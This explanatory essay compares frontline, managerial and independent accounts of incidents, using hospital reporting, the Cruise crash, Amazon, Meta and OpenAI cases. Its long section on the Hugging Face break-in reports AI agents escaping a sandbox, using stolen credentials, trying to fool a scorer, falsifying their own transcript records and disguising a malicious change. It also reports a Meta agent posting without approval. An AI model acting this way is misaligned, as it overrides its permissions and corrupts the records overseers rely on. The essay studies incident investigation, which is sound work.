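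Patients and customers see yet another part of the work. *Using clinical supervision to improve the quality and safety of patient care* recounts that Robert Francis, who chaired the public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, recommended paying more attention to the narratives in patients' complaints. A relative who sits by a bed all afternoon may notice that nobody answers the call bell, which staff are unlikely to write down.

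England's health service has since built some of this into its rules. In 2022 NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which replaced an earlier framework centred on serious incidents. Hospitals now have more freedom to investigate the incidents they could learn most from. NHS England also expects them to ask the affected patients, families and staff what questions they want answered, and to hear their accounts. In its guidance, it tells investigators to treat them all as credible sources and not to put one person's truth above another's.

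This is a good rule for an interview, because people say more to somebody who takes them seriously. It is less help in writing the final report. If the engineer says she gave two warnings and the shift lead says she gave none, the investigator must decide between them or admit that nobody can tell.

### Testers and users of AI systems

In 2025, two AI companies described how their measurements had missed something that people noticed. In April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. In a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said its automated evaluations and its trials with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, began withdrawing it within days, and called the release the wrong decision.

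None of OpenAI's release evaluations specifically tracked flattery, so the testers' unease was better evidence about it than the good scores were. But the unease was vague, and OpenAI did not publish how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out fine. A company can't hold back a release every time testers feel uneasy, but it could ask them for the conversations that bothered them and then measure what those conversations had in common.

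Later that summer, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour. The system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

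Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, and its engineers at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints were inconsistent because different faults produced different symptoms, but a reviewer might have taken the inconsistency as a sign that users were imagining the problem. Both companies wrote their own histories, but neither had an obvious reason to invent evidence that its tests were inadequate.

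### When the people who were there are wrong

People who were present misremember, as the memory experiments show, and they have reasons to protect themselves. The engineer may have asked her shift lead only once, after the deletion, and now sincerely remember two earlier requests, or she may have invented them to shift the blame. Other people also sometimes help with a first-person report. In *Exploring the strategies used by managers to support midwives experiencing adverse events* (2026), a manager in South Africa's Gauteng province describes guiding midwives as they complete the incident form. This may help a shaken midwife get the times right, but it also gives the manager a chance to influence her account.

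Even candid talk among colleagues has weaknesses. Sanne (2008), in *Incident reporting or storytelling*, studied Swedish railway maintenance technicians who reported few incidents but told each other stories about them. The stories usually neglected root causes and did not spread far. Everyone on a team can therefore have a story about a danger that nobody with the power to fix it has heard about.

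Supporters of the people-first view reply that reviewers need these accounts to know which records to look for. Suppose the engineer says she made her first request at about 02:05 and a colleague was in the room. The reviewer can ask the colleague, check door-badge data to see whether the shift lead was there, and find out whether the shift lead opened the agent's session afterwards. Nobody who had seen only a log entry about a deleted table would think to collect this evidence. Some of it may also expire within weeks, so a reviewer who interviews her late can lose the evidence that would have tested her account.

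The Horizon case supports this reply. The sub-postmasters could not see the fault records, but their complaints gave people with access a good reason to check them. Their accounts were useful even if they did not understand the software and some of them got details wrong.

Interviewing witnesses first doesn't give their accounts priority over a reliable record that contradicts them. Witness accounts of the Flight 587 crash could not have overruled the flight recorder, however early investigators had collected them. A reviewer who hears people first can also become attached to a vivid story and then read the records in its favour. One safeguard is to write down, before opening the records, what they should show if each account is true. If the engineer says she phoned the shift lead, the phone system should have logged a call at about 02:05, though not what she said. If the system was working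 and logged no such call, that counts against her account.

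## The case for letting managers settle the official account

People who want managers to settle the official account argue first that managers can gather more evidence. The on-call engineer in the invented incident can't look up the phone system's records or make the shift lead give a statement. Her manager can do both, and can also ask the database team who else had the agent's credential that night. Each frontline witness sees part of an incident, and somebody has to put the parts together before the company tells its customers anything.

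*Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center* describes a hospital in Iowa City that reviews all its safety reports daily. A team of physicians, nurses, engineers and quality officers also meets three times a week to look for problems in the hospital's systems. A nurse who reports a mislabelled sample may not know that two other wards had the same problem, but this team would.

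Managers also filter out false alarms like those in Microsoft's incident records. Customers who were notified of every false alarm would soon stop reading the notices. But someone may also filter out a real warning, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

Finally, the company is legally responsible for what it tells a regulator. A manager who may have to defend a statement in court has good reason to check it, but also to leave it out.

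### Who grades the harm

A company that wants to compare its incidents needs people to grade them in the same way, and frontline staff often don't. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 nurses at two hospitals to grade the harm in the same nine scenarios. The nurses' agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If nurses grade their own incidents, the number recorded as serious will depend partly on who was on duty.

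Giving the job to managers doesn't by itself end disagreement. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports two large surveys in which hospital quality, risk and safety managers graded nine scenarios. For three scenarios, fewer than 60% of the managers agreed on a single score. A small team that grades everything would probably be more consistent, but it could repeat the same errors.

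Other studies have measured how often a second reader disagrees with the first grade. Kovacevic, Schurr and Dell'Orfano (2018), in *Accuracy of Medication Safety Report Severity Level Among Disciplines*, checked the severity grades on 449 medication reports at one medical centre. The reporter's grade was accurate in 77.5% of reports, and about a hundred needed changing. Nurses, pharmacists and physicians were about equally accurate.

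An agreement rate doesn't show whether reviewers raised or lowered the grades, and studies elsewhere have found both. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* found physical or psychological harm in 107 of 388 incidents that staff had graded as "no harm". One reason was that reporters had explained medication errors away afterwards. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners read prisoners' medical records, and the research team then checked 335 of the cases. The two agreed on 69%. Where they differed, the doctors had often proposed that poor care had caused harm, and the team thought it had not.

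*Getting the whole story* compares patients' complaints with staff reports about the same events. Patients described more harm than staff did in 59.6% of the events. Of the 78 events that patients described as major harm or death, staff had recorded 69.2% as low harm, no harm or a near miss. A manager who raises the harm grade a nurse gave after reading a family's complaint is also overriding frontline staff, and may well be right, although patients sometimes blamed the hospital for outcomes that staff did not attribute to it.

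These results support having a second reader, but they are weaker support for making that reader a manager. The researchers presumably had little to lose from a high grade, while a manager whose own decision is in question has more reason to prefer a low one.

### How a manager can override an account

The table applies five methods to the invented incident.

| Method | The engineer's account | The company's account |
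|---|---|---|
| Regrading | Highest severity: customer records lost | Low severity: brief unavailability |
| Rewording | "The agent deleted the customer table" | "The customer table became unavailable" |
| Narrowing the question | Why did nobody stop the agent? | Who set up the agent's credential? |
| Legal review | "I asked twice for someone to stop it" | A lawyer removes the sentence, since it suggests the company ignored a warning |
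| Not passing it up | Her statement is in the ticket | The summary for executives doesn't mention it |

Any of these changes could be legitimate. An executive can't read every ticket, for instance. A reader with only the company's account can't tell a correction from a cover-up, because both produce the same tidy document. The four cases below are useful because some of the earlier accounts became public.

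### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

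Cruise (2024) later filed the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report with California's utilities commission. The firm's lawyers had collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The report shows almost hour by hour who knew about the dragging.

A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took over 100 photos and videos. Instead of posting them in the usual chat channel, he followed instructions to bring his phone to Cruise's offices, which he believed were meant to protect the woman's privacy. At 3:45 a.m. a director of systems integrity posted in a channel with 77 employees that, according to the car's data, it had driven on with her underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed, and the senior leaders discussed it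 at 6:45.

By then Cruise had issued a press statement that did not mention the dragging, and its press team had a line for reporters that the car stopped completely as soon as it hit her. The leaders decided not to amend the statement. One employee recalled them reasoning that Cruise would "lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". The press team kept giving reporters the false line that day. It stayed in the team's plans until October 13, when a company lawyer wrote "I don't think we can say this". So legal review can also make an account more accurate.

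Cruise's managers did have good evidence that another car hit the woman first, because a 14-second video showing this reached the company within minutes. Early news stories blamed the taxi for the whole accident, and the fire department's announcement didn't mention the other car. According to Quinn Emanuel, correcting this story became almost the only purpose of the company's emergency discussions. The focus narrowed to who hit the woman first, a question managers could answer without mentioning the dragging.

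#### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise staff met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, on the morning of October 3. As they prepared, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then take questions. The presenter's home internet kept failing, the regulators did not see the whole video, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Cruise sent them the file that afternoon.

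An hour later, staff gave a similar presentation to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV says the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. Several Cruise employees remember playing the full video, but one does not believe they did. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Luu, a technology industry writer who has published detailed notes on the investigation, quotes a message Cruise staff exchanged after the meeting: "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian".

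The plan worked once, at a meeting later that day with city transport, police and fire officials. Luu's notes record that the officials saw the video without interruptions, and one of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two of the four Cruise employees there were shocked, because they apparently hadn't known about this either.

The failures in Cruise's written reports are easier to judge because they don't depend on anyone's memory or internet connection. NHTSA's rules required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted the first report. Colleagues had him change "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody added the dragging. One of the two people who approved the draft was the deputy general counsel who had called the dragging the biggest issue a few hours earlier.

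A week later the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates or news of the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", referring to her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise did not include the dragging until its third report, a month after the crash, after General Motors had pressed for a fuller account and Cruise's chief legal officer had overruled a colleague who thought one unnecessary.

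#### Findings and penalties

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators. But its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own.

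Ten months later Cruise accepted a harsher version of events. Prosecutors charged it with providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), in which prosecutors suspend a charge while a company meets certain conditions. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, and the state utilities commission fined it a further $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial, so the agreement is not the same as a verdict, but it is hard to reconcile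 with the idea that Cruise merely relied too much on a video.

Cruise's managers had no evidence that contradicted the engineer. Everyone at Cruise who knew about the second movement agreed that it had happened, but they disagreed about whom to tell. They also disagreed about how serious it was. The safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but the chief executive and chief operating officer thought the data didn't justify it, given the cars' overall record. On this question the managers did have a wider view than the people who had studied one crash, but Cruise recalled 950 systems a month later because of the accident.

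Cruise lost some frontline evidence while it argued about its response. Fortune (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel's investigation never established exactly what Cruise's remote operators saw that night. One operator had told an internal interviewer that the car was already pulling over. The firm learned of this operator, and of another who described hearing bumps, only after mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

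Luu thinks such conduct is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If he is right, Cruise was unusual mainly because regulators could demand the video.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

The dispute over Amazon's December 2025 outage is mostly about its cause. Staff blamed the Kiro agent, and the company blamed user error. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the Financial Times story, gives more detail from both sides. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers in this outage and a second one did not need another person's approval,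 which is normally required.

If Amazon's tools inherited their users' permissions, then the agent automatically got one engineer's excessive access. "User error" describes the engineer's part but leaves out the policy of inheriting permissions, which managers presumably chose.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon could test this by comparing how often the agent deletes whole environments with how often engineers do so when working by hand with the same permissions. If the rates are about the same, Amazon is right, but if engineers almost never do it, the agent's choice was a large part of the cause. Amazon's managers can make that comparison more easily than any single engineer, which is a reason to let them settle the official account. However, TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues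 blamed on AI tools* says the company never made its internal report on the outage public.

The two sides also describe the severity differently. Amazon called the outage brief, although it lasted 13 hours. But it mainly affected China, according to Engadget, and the Financial Times itself considered it far less serious than the 15-hour outage in October 2025 that took ChatGPT and other services offline. A severity scale that grades duration and reach separately would have let both sides state their point without contradicting each other.

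In March 2026 a similar argument arose over an internal Amazon document. Fortune reports that documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

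If Amazon is right, the deletion corrected an early guess, as managers should do, but otherwise it removed the most useful line in the document. A dated note of who deleted the phrase and what evidence changed their mind would help readers tell which happened.

### Meta and the agent's bad advice

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. Futurism, relaying reports by The Information and The Verge, says the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and another employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta graded the incident SEV1, its second-highest level.

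A spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson said that a disclaimer and the employee's own reply showed that the employee knew it was a bot, and that nothing would have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had known better or made other checks.

Most of this is probably true. Meta's managers could read the whole forum thread and check access records to see whether anyone had opened the exposed data. The engineer who changed the permissions may not have known who had prompted the agent or what other people did during those two hours. If the access records show that nobody opened the data, the managers based their reassurance on better evidence than any one engineer had.

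But the statement also focuses only on who changed the permissions. According to Futurism, the agent had already acted without permission by publishing its answer. If it had shown the answer only to the engineer who asked, that engineer might have noticed the mistake or kept it off the forum. Meta could reasonably conclude that the second employee should have checked, but it should also examine why the agent could post on its own. A reader of the public statement would have no reason to ask about that.

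Meta's staff and its spokesperson seem to agree on the facts, though they may disagree about the cause. The internal severity grade is the best evidence that managers took the incident seriously. A company can therefore grade an incident's severity honestly for its own use while its public account makes it sound like one person's carelessness.

### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

Sometimes staff and managers have the same evidence and disagree about what it predicts. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Months later, an attack at Tumbler Ridge Secondary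 School in British Columbia killed eight people and injured 27, and the user was the suspect. OpenAI then contacted the police itself.

The retellings differ on who made the decision. The Standard reports that some employees read the posts as a sign of real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the police, but that leaders decided against it. The Decoder also attributes the decision to management. Fortune (2026) reports that the group of staff debated the matter and decided against an alert themselves, which would mean that no manager overruled them. All three rely on the Wall Street Journal, so the agreement between The Standard and The Decoder is not independent confirmation that management made the decision.

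OpenAI's spokesperson said the posts had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It also argued that alerting the police more readily could cause unintended harm. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

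The attack doesn't by itself prove the decision was unreasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent descriptions and one of those users later attacks someone. Reporting them all would send the police 9,999 useless leads and one good one, and some of the people reported might come to harm. Managers who have seen many such cases may know this better than an employee reading one alarming conversation.

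However, the employees who wanted to alert the police had singled out this account from all those that were flagged. If staff argue this strongly over only twenty accounts a year, reporting all twenty is a small burden, even if nineteen are harmless. OpenAI's managers would need to know how often the cases that alarmed their own reviewers turned out to be serious, rather than how often flagged accounts did in general. The staff and managers disagreed about how serious this case was. The managers had the authority to decide, but nothing OpenAI has said in these reports shows that they had that figure or any facts about the user that the staff lacked.

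### When a manager is right to override

A manager who changes a frontline account should be able to name the evidence that its writer lacked. Saying that management has reviewed the matter does not justify the change. In the invented incident, "brief unavailability" would be justified if the database team had restored the table by 02:25 and confirmed that no rows were missing. "Operator error" would need different evidence, such as a session record showing that a person typed the command.

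It also matters when people had the evidence. Cruise's first press statement left out the dragging, which was an honest mistake if its staff are right that at 12:53 a.m. nobody involved knew about it. A few hours later the omission was a choice, because Cruise's leaders had heard about the dragging and let the statement stand.

The original report should be kept alongside the new version, and its writer should have a chance to object. This doesn't happen automatically. At University of Utah Health, for example, safety reports go to a manager who investigates and decides whether to follow up with the person who filed them, so a nurse could file a report and never learn what the manager concluded.

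Managers who follow the evidence should raise some grades as well as lower others. On the night of the crash, Cruise staff first called it a "Sev-1", the level for minor collisions, and the company raised it to "Sev-0", for major incidents, less than two hours later, according to Luu's notes. If a company's managers change fifty grades in a year and lower forty-seven of them, somebody should find out why.

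Managers may lower grades for an innocent reason, since many companies sensibly tell on-call staff to grade high when in doubt. To check, the company could have someone with no stake in the reports grade a sample of the originals against the evidence, without seeing the engineers' or managers' grades. If that person's grades mostly match the engineers', the managers have probably been lowering grades for reasons other than the evidence.

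## The case for outside investigators, and the Hugging Face investigation

People who want outsiders to decide what happened would go much further than a spot check of severity grades. They argue that everyone inside an organisation hopes for some findings more than others. In the invented incident, the on-call engineer wants her two warnings on record, while the shift lead wishes she had never given them. The manager has customers to reassure and may have approved the agent's credential. The final report can go wrong without anyone lying if each of them stops looking once the evidence suits them.

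Outside investigators have weaknesses too. They arrive late, know the systems less well than insiders and depend on insiders for evidence. They may also be working for the company under investigation, as when Cruise and General Motors hired Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the argument. OpenAI, whose agents broke in, published an account, as did Hugging Face and a small group of outside researchers. Readers can compare the accounts to see what each group found that the others missed.

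### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they instead used an internal software package server as a message board, reached the internet and found exposed Hugging Face credentials there. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, had a smaller part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

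### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI is the only source for most of what its staff knew before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May 12. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not permitted. Responders traced the network alert of June 27 to an ExploitGym run. By OpenAI's account, they also recognised that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

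OpenAI's chronology gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have had a sensible reason, since an alert about agents probing a network is less alarming when the agents are being tested on how well they can break into systems.

On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the package server offline. The people who investigated the next day found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of it. They shut the server down, preserved its storage, closed the route they had found and told the software's developer about the flaw. The tests restarted on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

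OpenAI writes that when the server failed, the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But two groups of staff had noticed the board, one of them eight days earlier. OpenAI needs a better way of passing warnings up if nobody told the leaders, or leaders who understand such warnings if they were told but did not see why the board mattered. The company has since announced new rules for escalating such behaviour, but it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

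These admissions are believable because they embarrass the company that made them. They are vaguest about who told whom, the subject on which people at OpenAI probably have the most to lose.

### How the two companies connected their records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken in and acknowledged that the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. Staff had used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and had informed law enforcement. They did not know which model was behind the attack, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model with no restrictions. The actual cause was a company testing its own models with reduced safeguards, a possibility the disclosure had not suggested.

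OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity around its package server. At first, its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face's announcement.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been storing in an account at a third company. They told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intruder. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server.

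The matching credentials were fairly weak evidence. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where a different attacker could also have found them, and OpenAI wrote only that the match made a common cause possible. The hostname was much stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to leave traces of an internal OpenAI server at Hugging Face. The two companies had also collected their records separately, so their agreement was real corroboration.

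OpenAI's transcripts would presumably have revealed the whole attack eventually, but nobody had known to look for it there. Hugging Face had apparently not recognised the hostname for what it was. This supports comparing records early, although nobody independent of both companies was involved at this stage.

### The public account and its corrections

OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. It attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts at four other services during the attack.

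Hugging Face also corrected its reconstruction of the attack, which appeared in late July and, according to Fortune (2026), ran to 23 pages. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, tracks the later edits. The company clarified that the campaign had lasted about four and a half days and that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half of them. It also withdrew wording that had implied the stolen files were answer keys to the test, writing only that their names and contents suggested a connection. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still assigns all of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions to the two-and-a-half-day period.

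The blog post treats these dated corrections as a good sign. That seems right, because neither company could have given a full account within a week.

Some statements were accurate but easy to misread. On July 28 OpenAI wrote that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The technical report later added that on July 19 a different internal model, from the same family as the company's next model, Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server. The July 28 statement was accurate because it covered only Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not plan to release this other model either. But a customer could reasonably have concluded from it that models related to Astra had behaved well.

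People also disagreed about who had acted. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, presents the model as the actor. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* objects that people had chosen the goal, the tools and the permissions. Amazon and its employees had a similar argument about Kiro, and in both cases both descriptions can be true.

#### Why the agents attacked

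The outside researchers made the most important change to the account. In July, OpenAI had written that its models broke in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of the tasks within hours of finding each other, days before the attack. Their messages and chains of thought were mostly about the test's automatic scorer. They expected it to check how they had got the answer, and they wanted to learn how it worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

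A chain of thought can misrepresent a model's reasons, but other evidence supports this explanation. An agent gains little by stealing an answer it already has, and OpenAI agrees in its August summary that most of the agents already had the correct one. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident.

The difference affects what a company should do next. If agents are looking for answers, the company can store the answers more securely. If they are trying to convince a scorer that they behaved properly, they have a reason to alter any record the scorer might read, including the transcripts that investigators would use later.

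### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI originally gave them two days on its premises, starting on the evening of July 29. It then invited them back for two days on August 5 and another two on August 15.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and a set of the agents' transcripts, including their chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about the incident and how the company had put the data together.

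#### Checking for missing transcripts

The investigators had about 80 transcripts at first. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied roughly 200, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A selection made this way can show what an attack looked like without showing how much of it is missing.

The investigators therefore used the message board to test how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered only around 30% of the relevant activity.

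This is the best evidence in the case for bringing in outsiders, because nobody had shown how incomplete the selection was until the investigators ran their test. OpenAI's staff may not have meant to hide anything, and they confirmed the problem with a larger sample once they knew about it.

Wijk and colleagues asked for broader data on August 3. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial extra time. The investigators agreed on the condition that their report could describe the gaps in the data. After they submitted a draft describing those gaps, OpenAI offered a larger dataset.

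For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators again traced 100 random messages. They matched 93 to the exact actions that produced them and six more to probable writers, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their set of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

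"Well over" is slightly generous if it rests on this sample alone. Suppose a share $p$ of all messages came from agents outside the set. The chance of finding no more than one such message in a random sample of 100 is

$$(1-p)^{100} + 100\,p\,(1-p)^{99}$$

This is still about 5% when $p$ is 4.7%, so the sample can't confidently rule out that nearly one message in twenty is missing. Even that would be far less than the 70% that had been missing a week earlier.

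#### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The investigators needed those times to establish which agent had done something first. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly in time.

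Suppose entry 100 in a transcript shows 14:00 and entry 120 shows 14:10. Entry 105 is a quarter of the way along, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. That estimate will be badly wrong if one of those twenty actions took eight minutes.

The investigators tested their time estimates by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from the known times around it. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur in clusters, where estimating is easy. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times they had read directly from transcripts were right to within a few seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

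The estimated times are accurate enough to show how the attack developed over several days, but less useful for deciding which of two agents acted first on a busy afternoon. For example, the investigators couldn't tell whether three agents had altered their own records before the agent whose technique spread to the others did, or whether the estimated times were wrong.

### Altered transcripts and unreliable analysis

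Agents had falsified tool-call records in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. A tool call is an instruction an agent sends to a piece of software, and the transcript normally records both the instruction and the result. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments like this and were easy to recognise. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but pointed out that a good enough forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. Their automated search also missed some alterations that they knew about from other evidence, so 7% is a minimum.

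The investigators learned only during their third visit that agents had succeeded in altering records. If OpenAI had not extended the original two days, their report would probably have treated the transcripts as a faithful record.

Some activity was missing because an agent lost the recent part of its transcript and memory when its working environment restarted, although its messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Some transcripts also ended too early. Allowing for these gaps, the investigators thought they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

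OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. That access would have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators saw several attempts to delete messages but none that succeeded. They thought successful tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out. A separate copy that agents could not reach would have shown whether any messages had been changed or deleted.

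#### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Greenblatt later described this output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

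One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators had no time to read much of the output from three of their twelve final searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks.

The analysis agents could also be too charitable. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

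GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to sort the evidence, was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company would have had less of a conflict of interest, but it would have needed access to OpenAI's confidential data.

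These problems matter least for findings the investigators could check by reading, such as a message or a falsified output. The widely reported figure of 700 attackers came from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, so it is better treated as an estimate. The weakest finding is that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. For that finding, the investigators relied on a model to search for deception, and that model had described a deceptive act too favourably.

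### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, from June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions for it to answer, six of which resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The answer was useful. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The answer also happens to place some of the responsibility outside OpenAI. None of the seven questions was about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well its staff had handled the warnings.

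Before the investigation, METR published a description of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarises. The table compares some of METR's requests with what the investigators got.

| METR's proposal | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers |
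| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly complete for the agreed dates after the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Judge whether the company's remedies would work | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators marked such cuts and stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had made no other redactions that mattered to their conclusions. The statement is valuable, but readers can't check it.

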